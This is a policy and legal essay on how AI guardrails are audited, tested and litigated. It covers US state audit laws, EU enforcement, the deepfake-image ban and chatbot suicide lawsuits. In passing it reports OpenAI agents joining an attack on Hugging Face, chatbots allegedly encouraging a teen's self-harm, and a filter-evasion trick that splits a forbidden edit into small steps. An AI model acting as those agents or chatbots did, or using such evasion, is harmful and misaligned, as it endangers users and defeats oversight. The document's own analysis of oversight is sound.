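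Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two designated organisations could test the same chatbot differently and reach opposite conclusions, and both would keep their designation. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of the bill that would have reduced this problem. Under that version, a state commission would have written a minimum standard for AI systems that meet California's legal requirements and an advanced standard for those that substantially exceed them. The final law contains neither standard.

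A company might still hire a designated organisation because the law's last clause makes an audit done to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts such an audit in California must be registered. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has more detailed rules on independence than the Illinois Act. An auditor may not evaluate a system that it designed or ran for the client. It may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. A person working on the audit may not seek a job with the client until that work is finished. An earlier version would also have barred such a job for 12 months afterwards. The final text has no waiting period,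 so someone who hopes to join an AI company has a reason to be lenient during the audit.

The report must disclose anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. This would be very useful in the coding firm's case, because an auditor engaged to assess "protection against malware" would have to disclose that nobody had tested requests spread over several messages. The firm could avoid this disclosure by narrowing the scope to "single-message requests". Desai warns that customers may mistake such limited findings for a broader endorsement. The law doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone but the client, or the client to publish it.

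Licensed accountants count as meeting most of these rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

At a hearing on an earlier draft, according to Citizen Portal's summary, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards and any framework for judging auditors. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that business would not work without audited financial statements. The Chamber was right about the standards. The final law allows for their absence by requiring auditors to use recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The comparison with financial statements also supports the Chamber's point, because financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that the whole market shares. But regulators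 can write standards while they set up the registry, which doesn't open for two years.

California is preparing auditors even though SB 53, its main AI safety law, doesn't yet require audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum expects more rules to follow and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". But the important dates in the three American laws fall in 2028 and 2029.

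### The Commission's power to inspect

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents from a provider. If the documents don't show whether the provider is complying, it can evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The provider may have to give access through a programming interface or hand over source code.

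The Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks applies regardless of what a company writes in its framework, so the Commission can ask whether a guardrail works. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and it can fine a provider that refuses access.

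These powers are much stronger than an Illinois auditor's, and the company doesn't choose the inspector. But staffing is limited. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and they can't examine every update to every model. The Commission doesn't have to inspect each provider regularly, so a company could go years without a visit, while Illinois guarantees a shallower check every year.

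The EU code of practice partly fills the gap by asking signatories to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. It makes an exception for a signatory that searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

In a one-page accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in outsiders, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

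The outsiders are to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Under this wording, the company sets the standard. If a developer intends its filter to block messages that name certain chemicals, a filter that reliably does so is operating as intended, even if it misses messages that describe the same chemicals without naming them.

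The companies are to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. Desai objects that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor". She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, published methods and independent review of their work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules, but the text of the accord supports her criticism.

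She was still describing these gaps on 6 November, more than five weeks after the signing. The government's main follow-up has been the Super Intelligence Force, a federal coordinating body that President Trump announced on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the force is due to deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

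It is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own Act only if the federal requirements include independent audits at least as strict. A voluntary page without audit rules would not qualify.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to go further by embedding third-party evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An evaluator who works inside a company could see a filter change on the day it happens, even one that a yearly auditor might never learn about.

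The value of such an arrangement depends on who selects the evaluators, which systems they can test, whether they can publish findings the company dislikes, and whether the company can dismiss them. Both pledges are voluntary, so either company could presumably end its arrangement unless a contract prevents it.

METR's inquiry into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face shows how much even a respected outsider can depend on the company it investigates. The Next Web reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. OpenAI could have slowed the work by supplying fewer credits, and a related model might overlook the same things as the model under investigation. METR still reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack, so the free credits didn't keep it from publishing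 unfavorable findings. But few nonprofits could have paid for that much computing themselves, and the next company under investigation may offer less.

### Why two audit reports are hard to compare

If two AI companies each publish a clean audit report, a buyer will find it hard to tell which product is safer, for several reasons.

The reports may cover different harms. One company might sell a chatbot to the public and worry most about biological weapons, while the other sells a coding agent to banks and worries about malware and stolen credentials. Readers couldn't use an overall verdict on each company to compare the two on malware. Auditors would have to report on each harm separately and name the exact configuration they examined.

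The companies also have reason to keep their filter designs secret. An auditor who works for both may know that one filter is far better, but confidentiality bars her from saying so. If one tester attacked both products with the same unpublished requests, the scores could be published without revealing how either filter works, so the law doesn't need to make the companies disclose their designs.

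A third difficulty is that the product keeps changing. If an Illinois auditor finishes in January and the developer releases a new model in February, the next audit may be eleven months away. A filter can change even sooner, as Claude Fable 5's did within weeks of launch. Quarterly retesting, as in AIUC-1, shortens the gap. A drafter could also tie new tests to specific changes: "The developer shall repeat the affected tests before it replaces a filter, retrains refusals or gives the model a new tool."

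Qualified people are also scarce. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence, and argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Illinois requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by hiring a few specialists, but it would be competing for them with other accounting firms and the AI companies.

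The hardest problem is that auditors depend on their clients. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. Neither rule stops a developer from switching to a more lenient auditor the next year. Very few companies meet the Act's thresholds for both computing power and revenue, so an auditor that loses one client may lose a large part of its business.

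A regulator could choose the auditor and bill the developer. The Illinois Act already charges each large developer a share of what the state spends on administering the law. The legislature could add the cost of audits to that bill and let the state assign the auditors. Developers would object that a state agency might send someone incompetent. The agency could reduce that risk by letting a developer reject one name from a list of three.

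### Levels of assurance and the missing standards

An audit report could also state how much work the auditor did. Accountants already distinguish between an examination and a review. In an examination, they gather enough evidence to state an opinion, for example that the controls worked. In a review, they do less and report only that nothing came to their attention that would require a change. For guardrails, a review might consist of interviews and reading the company's test results, while an examination would also include the auditor's own attacks on the guardrails. A bank that wants a chatbot to explain its opening hours could reasonably accept a review.

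The two grades in the earlier version of SB 813 measured how good the AI system was, not how thoroughly it was audited. Quality and thoroughness need separately labeled scales, because a company might put a mediocre product through a very thorough audit and advertise the thoroughness as if it were a safety grade.

Neither scale helps much without a shared standard for the guardrails themselves. The best-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, is a management standard that describes how a company should organise its work on AI, including risk assessment and regular review. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it. A certificate is decent evidence that a company has a procedure and follows it. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no pass mark for resistance to jailbreaks, and the coding firm could probably have earned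 a certificate.

In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act. Once the EU formally adopts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and the EU then postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Developers of general-purpose models can use the code of practice until standards for those models are ready.

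### Two companies under the same criteria

Even without a shared standard, an auditor could apply the same criteria to two products. Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, sell chatbots, and the harm in question is malware. Alder's well-trained model refuses 98% of forbidden requests, but its output filter stops only half of the harmful answers that remain. Birch's model refuses just 60%, but its filter stops 97.5% of the remaining harmful answers.

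Out of 1,000 forbidden requests, Alder's model answers 20 and its filter stops 10 of those answers. Birch's model answers 400 and its filter stops 390, so each product gives 10 harmful answers.

Both companies would fail a rule that set a minimum for each part, say 95% for refusals and 90% for the filter. They might well pass an Illinois-style audit, though. If Alder's framework relies on "trained refusals" and Birch's on "advanced classifiers", each company has substantially complied with its own framework, and a reader couldn't tell from the two reports which is safer.

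Now suppose that the auditor tests the whole product, counts mistaken refusals, and then repeats the test with one layer out of action:

| Test, per 1,000 requests | Limit | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers given, product as sold | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless requests stopped, product as sold | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Harmful answers given, filter not working | 50 | 20 | 400 |
| Harmful answers given, refusals not working | 50 | 500 | 25 |

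The last row assumes that the filter catches the same share of harmful answers however the request is worded, but a wording that gets past the model may also get past the filter.

Both products pass as sold, but both fail once a layer is lost. Birch can easily fix part of its problem by having the service stop answering if the filter crashes, until the filter is running again. An auditor can check this by switching the filter off in a test copy. Alder has no equivalent fix. When someone finds a jailbreak that defeats its model's refusals, the model keeps running and Alder's staff may not notice.

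But Birch's shutdown doesn't help if the filter is running and an attacker has learned to evade it. To stay within 50 harmful answers, Birch would then have to raise its refusal rate from 60% to 95%, and Alder would need a filter that stops 95% of harmful answers, up from 50%. The limit of 50 therefore requires each company to build a second strong layer, much as the rule with separate minimums did, and that layer will probably stop more harmless requests too. A regulator might drop the last two limits for malware that any competent programmer could write, and let both companies sell their current systems, but it should keep those limits for help with biological weapons, where a single new jailbreak could do the damage.

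## The EU ban on sexual deepfake systems as a worked example

The auditor who tested Alder and Birch could compare each product's harmful answers with a fixed limit. The EU's ban on sexual deepfake systems sets no such limit, although a company can break it just by selling an image generator with inadequate safeguards.

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake picture, video or recording that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce such material without the person's consent or that produce child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced the ban by adding two points to Article 5, the Act's list of forbidden practices. The obvious targets are "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude, but the ban can also apply to an ordinary photo editor or chatbot.

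*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new wording. Point (ba) prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of a system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. Point (bb) applies the same ban to systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in an older EU directive, and has no exception for consent. Article 5(1a) sets out when a provider or deployer breaks either rule.

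### How the ban got into a simplification bill

Earlier in 2026, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok caused outrage by generating nude pictures of people without their consent, according to tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes*. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok helped create millions of explicit images, some of them showing minors. Grok is a general chatbot, so a ban on apps made for undressing people would not have covered it.

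The EU was already amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the Act and postpone its duties for high-risk systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, thought the European Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with sexual deepfakes. He told Entrevue that he wanted to ban the technology itself instead of reprimanding platforms. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to a document from the Council of the EU (2026), and the regulation entered into force on 27 July.

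In April, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, had asked for a ban that excluded pictures of people who do not exist. It wanted the ban to cover only systems that had no adequate safeguards and whose providers did nothing about misuse. The final text is close to this but stricter in one respect. Article 5(1a) calls for safeguards that prevent the images as well as correct misuse, so a provider with weak filters cannot escape the ban just by reacting quickly to complaints, as it might have under AlgorithmWatch's wording.

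*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues that legislators rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure, because Article 112 of the Act already provided for a review of forbidden practices. A review could have gathered evidence on how well image filters work before legislators chose the words "reasonable and adequate". But it would also have left the tools on the market longer, because legislators would still have had to amend the Act afterwards.

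EDRi is right that the haste caused a problem. Companies had to comply with the ban before they had final guidance. The Commission published draft guidelines explaining the ban only on the day it began to apply, and is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

### Which images count

Recital 12 of the regulation contains most of the detail on what the ban covers. Recitals are the legislature's explanations at the start of an EU law. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that they are not binding on their own, but that courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. The table applies recital 12 to pictures that someone might make of a colleague who has not consented.

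| What the system produces | Does point (ba) cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic nude of the colleague | Yes | She is identifiable and did not consent |
| The same nude, standing on Mars | Yes | The setting need not be realistic |
| Her face on a cartoon body | No | The body is not realistic |
| The colleague in a bikini | No | The picture reveals no intimate parts |
| A nude of a woman who does not exist | No | It shows no identifiable person |
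| An existing nude photograph of her, made brighter | No | It exposes nothing new |
| An existing topless photograph of her, altered to remove the rest of her clothes | Yes | It exposes more than before |

People could turn these rows into labelling instructions fairly easily, although some cases would need a further rule. For example, the recital counts exposed buttocks as an intimate part, so labellers would need to know whether an image of someone in a thong counts. The ban also doesn't cover some real harm, such as the humiliation a woman may well feel if she finds a fake bikini picture of herself on a colleague's phone.

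A filter can't detect whether the person in a photograph has consented, but a general image service can avoid the problem by blocking all realistic nudity in edits of uploaded photographs. It would then refuse a woman planning breast surgery who wants to see a simulation of the result, even though the recital treats such simulations as lawful if the patient consents. This refusal wouldn't violate the ban, which sets no limit on over-blocking.

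A service that exists to make sexual images of real people can't avoid the problem this way. Under recital 12, it should have a reliable way to collect consent and prove it later. A site for adult performers might require the person shown to log in, verify her identity and approve each picture. Having the uploader tick a box that says "I have permission" would not prove that she consented.

Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* quotes a critic, Semenzin, who argues that whoever creates or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims never have to prove its absence. Under the recital, purpose-built services should be able to demonstrate consent, which partly meets this demand. The recital doesn't settle who has the burden of proof when a victim sues the person who shared the image.

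### When a provider is responsible

A provider can break the ban in two ways. The first is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to generate the forbidden material. Under the AI Act, intended purpose depends partly on how the provider advertises the system, so a provider that advertises an app as a way to "see anyone without clothes" can't avoid the ban by calling it a photo editor in the terms.

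The second applies to systems made for other purposes. Such a system breaks the ban if its design, training, abilities or features make the forbidden material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get that material without "significant technical modification", and the safeguards are inadequate. All three conditions must hold, so a company may lawfully sell a model that can draw naked people.

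Since the Grok scandal, hardly any company that lets users edit photographs of people can credibly claim that it did not foresee the misuse, though a company whose product only draws floor plans still could.

"Reproducible" is less clear. It probably excludes an accidental nude that nobody can produce again. But suppose a prompt gets past a filter once in 40 attempts. Someone who wants a picture of one classmate can resubmit it until it works, so a regulator could reasonably call that reproducible. The provider could answer that the prompt fails 97.5% of the time, and the regulation sets no rate that would settle the question.

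The phrase "significant technical modification" has a similar problem, because the regulation doesn't define it. Rewording a request is clearly not a technical modification, and retraining a model on thousands of new pictures looks like a significant one, but switching off a filter in downloaded software falls somewhere in between.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency that generates a nude by accident has not broken it, even if the provider should have installed better filters. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, adds that the Act's duties for deployers do not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. If a teenager uses an app at home to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph, the AI Act therefore applies to the company that supplied the app, while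 the teenager's conduct is mainly a matter for national criminal law.

### What makes safeguards adequate

Article 5(1a) requires "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent the output, even under foreseeable misuse, and that correct any misuse the provider observes or hears about. This is a reasonableness standard, although recital 12 makes it more specific than most such standards.

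The recital lists measures that could count:

- cleaning the training data
- refusal training
- safe prompt design and controls on outputs
- "runtime prompt guardrails"
- classifiers and filters
- usage restrictions
- detection of abuse
- a way for people to report material and have the provider act on it

These are examples, so a provider doesn't need all of them, and even having all of them wouldn't be enough if users could easily get past them. To be adequate, measures have to match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce in each specific case the likelihood" of forbidden output. If much better filters are available, a company probably can't defend its list of banned words by pointing to competitors with similar lists. Even a company with the best filter on the market needs evidence that the filter works in its own product.

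The article's phrase "reliably prevent" is stricter than the recital's "sufficiently reduce", and the article prevails. "In each specific case" might refer to each AI system or to each attempt by a user, and the second would be much harder for a provider to satisfy. Neither the article nor the recital specifies a percentage, a number of attempts or a level of attacker skill, so authorities might disagree about whether a filter that stops 99% of attempts is acceptable.

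Companies can comply more confidently with another AI Act duty than with the deepfake ban. Providers of older generative systems had until the same day, 2 December, to mark their output as AI-generated in machine-readable form. Article 50, which contains that duty, expressly takes cost and technical feasibility into account. William Fry explains that the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board have also accepted a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way to show compliance. No such code exists for the deepfake ban. The Commission's guidelines on forbidden practices date from February 2025, before legislators added the ban, so William Fry considers the recitals an important source for now.

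The final guidelines would help most if they described a test. For example, testers with ordinary accounts could make 3,000 attempts to undress adult volunteers in photographs. The service would pass if no more than three attempts succeeded and no single method worked more than once in 100 tries. The volunteers' consent to the pictures would keep the test legal without distorting the result, because the filter has no information about consent. Commission guidelines do not bind courts, so courts could reject these numbers, but companies and authorities would at least be measuring the same thing.

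Testing for child sexual abuse material is harder because a tester who produces it may commit a crime. Recital 13 states that the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming, but it ties this to defences under national law. A company that tests in two countries may therefore need legal advice in both. It could reduce the legal risk by testing only whether the system blocks forbidden requests before generating an image, but this would not test the filter on finished images.

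The regulation also sets no deadline for correcting misuse. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored* that the United States and the United Kingdom now require the removal of sexual deepfakes within 48 hours, while EU law has no fixed period. Repairing a system may take longer than deleting a picture, but a provider that leaves a known method of misuse working for three months will struggle to argue that its safeguards are adequate.

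### An image service with several filters

Suppose a company runs a website where users upload a photograph and describe the change they want. The company kept nude photographs out of its training data and trained the model to refuse sexual edits. It filters both requests and finished pictures, and it has a button for reporting abuse. Since misuse is plainly foreseeable, the company's defence depends on how well these measures work.

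William Fry advises providers to assess in writing whether forbidden output is foreseeable and reproducible, keep evidence of their safeguards and tests, and have a process for acting on reports. For this company, the test results matter most. A filter with a low overall failure rate can still fail often against one trick. Suppose testers obtained three forbidden pictures in 3,000 attempts, a rate of 0.1%, but all three came from asking for the change in a series of small edits, which they had tried only five times. That trick may work more than half the time, and anyone who learns of it could get the same result. The company should try it another 100 times, repair the filter and test again.

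It would also need records of how it handles reports. If a user reported the trick, the log should show when someone read the report, when the filter changed and whether the trick still worked afterwards.

This evidence would give the company a strong but not certain case. If users made 50,000 attempts a month, a true failure rate of 0.1% would still produce 50 forbidden pictures. The company could argue that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such pictures, but a lawyer for someone depicted in one could argue that they don't reliably prevent them.

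### An app that relies on its terms

A second company rents an image model from a large provider and sells it in an app under its own name. The app's terms forbid pictures of anyone who has not consented, and the company has added no other protection.

William Fry notes that usage restrictions are only one of several measures in the recital, and concludes that a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show that its measures are adequate. That seems right. The provider would need evidence that the clause itself reduces the number of prohibited images, and someone who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate is unlikely to be deterred by terms he hasn't read.

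The company may be in a better position if the rented model comes with the large provider's filters switched on, because its app would have technical safeguards, even though another company built them. The company would have to obtain the provider's test results, confirm that they cover the configuration in the app, and pass on any reports of misuse. If it had paid extra to have the filters switched off, an authority would probably treat that as strong evidence against it.

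Contract terms might also carry more weight if the company knew all its customers. Suppose it sold the app only to 12 furniture shops, which use it to place sofas in photographs of empty rooms. Forbidden pictures might not be foreseeable in that case, and under the recital, measures need only be "reasonable for the specific AI system". But an employee could still upload a photograph of a colleague, and the company cannot know in advance whether an authority would have expected a filter.

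### A model that anyone can download

A third developer publishes the weights of an image model with a small program that runs it and filters its output. An open-source licence doesn't exempt the developer, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover Article 5. Publishing the weights without the program might avoid the ban, since the ban applies to AI systems and the Act distinguishes a system from the model inside it. However, recital 12 mentions open-source releases when it discusses correcting misuse, so legislators evidently expected the ban to reach at least some of them.

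The developer's main difficulty is that a user may have to do very little to get round the protection. If changing one line of the program removes the filter, the developer can hardly call that a significant technical modification. If the developer had also kept nude pictures out of the training data, users would have to retrain the model on their own pictures, which looks more significant. But someone else may already have retrained the model and posted the result as a small add-on file that takes a minute to install. The regulation does not indicate whether the test applies to the retraining, which was a significant modification, or to the installation, which was not.

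The developer would therefore need to test the model as people run it: with the filter removed, after light retraining, and with common add-on files. The developer should also document what it removed from the training data.

The developer also cannot recall the copies that people already have. Recital 12 requires only corrective measures that are reasonable for the way the provider released the system. The developer could publish a safer version, withdraw the old one and ask hosting sites to delete the add-on files. It is unsettled whether this is enough when thousands of people keep the old version.

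Campaigners disagree on the answer. AlgorithmWatch warned that the ban could go beyond its purpose when applied to open-source AI, while Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of downloadable models. The choice matters less for commercial nudification, because anyone who strips out the filter and sells access to the result is also a provider, and their purpose is obvious. Authorities can act against that person whatever they decide about the original developer. They can't use the AI Act against someone who runs the altered model at home for private use. In those cases, the developer's own precautions are the only protection the Act can require.

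### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. Jarovsky notes that "small mid-caps", the next size up, do not get the lower maximum under this ban. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €700 million, while a nudification company with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000. The owner of a profitable app might treat that as a business expense, so an order to take the app off the market would be a greater threat.

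National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. The Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for certain systems, including many whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model and some that are part of very large online platforms. The AI Office would probably handle a case like Grok's, while a national authority would probably handle one against the app with the rented model. The two authorities could judge similar filters differently until the courts or the final guidelines settle the standard. People can also complain to the authorities or, according to the Commission, enforce the ban directly in court.

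Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, told Entrevue that the ban should at least make large companies think harder about protective measures. Small foreign sites will be harder to reach. Article 2 of the amended Act, in the version prepared by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), covers providers outside the EU that place systems on the EU market, but an authority can't collect a fine if it can't find the site's owner.

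Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, including 46 women, who were depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. Only eight had manipulated images live on the sites. Twenty-two members appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to an AI tool. Someone who runs such a page may neither supply nor use the AI system, so the ban may not apply to them. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover these pages.

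The Commission is also putting pressure on the companies that people use to find the apps. On 2 December it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep nudification apps from spreading. Such a request can lead to an investigation and a fine, though tv3.lt notes that it is not a finding that anyone broke the law. An app store is much easier to find than an app's owner, and it can remove the app before anyone decides whether the app's safeguards were adequate.

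## How courts and regulators judge a guardrail after someone is harmed

An EU authority can fine the owner of a nudification app before any victim comes forward. In the United States, disputes over chatbot guardrails have mostly begun after someone died or was injured, and a court then has to decide whether the company should have protected that person better. The best-known cases concern two teenage boys who each died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot.

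### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities. He died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises her allegations that Sewell withdrew from his family, quit the basketball team and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, allegedly blamed social media. Garcia alleged that moments before his death, Sewell told the character he could come home to it right now, and it asked him to. She also alleged that the company did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle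 lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed one claim, for intentionally causing emotional distress. On free speech, Legal Newsline quotes her finding that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together" by a language model are speech. A judge at that stage has to assume the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling meant only that Garcia could win if she proved them.

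Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. The law firm Winston & Strawn reads her as holding that the app is a product when the alleged defect lies in its design rather than in its ideas or expression. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, treats the question as still open. Winston & Strawn's reading fits her reasoning better because, according to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, she relied on alleged design faults such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools. But an early ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts.

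In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. They did not disclose the terms, and the settlements still needed court approval, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Garcia's case will therefore almost certainly end without a ruling on whether Character.AI's guardrails were adequate.

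Adam Raine died in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT guided him through methods of suicide and offered to help him write a note (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged his messages but did not intervene (Law Commentary, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide*). An amended complaint also alleges that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards on self-harm in the months before he died (Ostrovsky, 2025).

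OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it said ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use, which forbid users from bypassing its protections.

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI and paused all 12 until a trial judge took them over. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. As of December 2026, 20 months after Adam's death, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT's protections were adequate.

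### Four ways to bring a claim

A claimant can use more than one of these routes, and the Raines' *First Amended Complaint* uses versions of all four.

| Route | What the claimant must show about the guardrail | A likely answer from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A reasonably careful company would have had a better one, and it would probably have prevented the harm | We could not have foreseen this, or something else caused it |
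| Design defect | The design caused the harm, and a safer one was feasible | A chatbot is not a product, or the safer design would have made it much less useful |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known how it could fail, and a warning would have changed what someone did | The risk was obvious or unknown, or a warning would have made no difference |
| Deception | The company made a false or misleading claim about it that mattered to customers | The claim was true, or too general to mislead anyone |

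### Negligence and the problem of cause

The flagged messages may be the Raines' best evidence of negligence. One flag proves little, because most flags are false when dangerous messages are rare. But if a system flags the same teenager repeatedly for months, a jury could well decide that a careful company would have stepped in. Either side can use OpenAI's point about the 100 referrals to help, which suggests that a guardrail was working, but also that the system detected danger 100 times and continued the conversation.

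The family must also show that stepping in would probably have saved him. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), causation will probably be the central issue in negligence claims, and the results will depend heavily on the facts of each case. A company can point to an illness that began earlier or to other sources of the same information, but it has more trouble blaming the software. A suit over a fatal overdose cites a California law that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice*.

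Some claimants argue that the company broke a statute, which in California can create a presumption of negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the first eight cases rely on the criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. These claimants have to show that a person or a company acted deliberately, which is a serious obstacle even though ChatGPT's words may read like encouragement.

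Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a claim of negligent undertaking. Under this rule, someone who takes on the job of protecting another person must do it with reasonable care. The rule suits guardrails, but it gives companies a reason not to scan for signs of distress, since a company that does might face a claim it could have avoided by never looking. Ordinary negligence should weaken that incentive.

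The duty is less certain when a user hurts someone else. Victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI in a federal court. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley (2026), *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). After the claimants amended several of the suits, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (reported on 25 November by Mathur-Ashton (2026), *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In suits over a shooting in Canada, OpenAI argues that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty to report a patient's credible threats (Field (2026), *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Yet OpenAI's own policy is to notify the police of an imminent and credible risk to others. The courts will have to decide whether a company's voluntary practice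 helps define what it owed the victims.

### Was a safer design available?

A claimant who alleges a design defect doesn't need to prove that the company was careless, but the law on defects applies to products. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in the California cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). It made a similar argument in Florida, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the courts agree that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, claimants can't allege a design defect and have to argue negligence or deception instead.

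If ChatGPT is a product, California law gives the claimants a considerable advantage. Under one of its tests, once they show that the design caused the harm, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states instead expect the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design.

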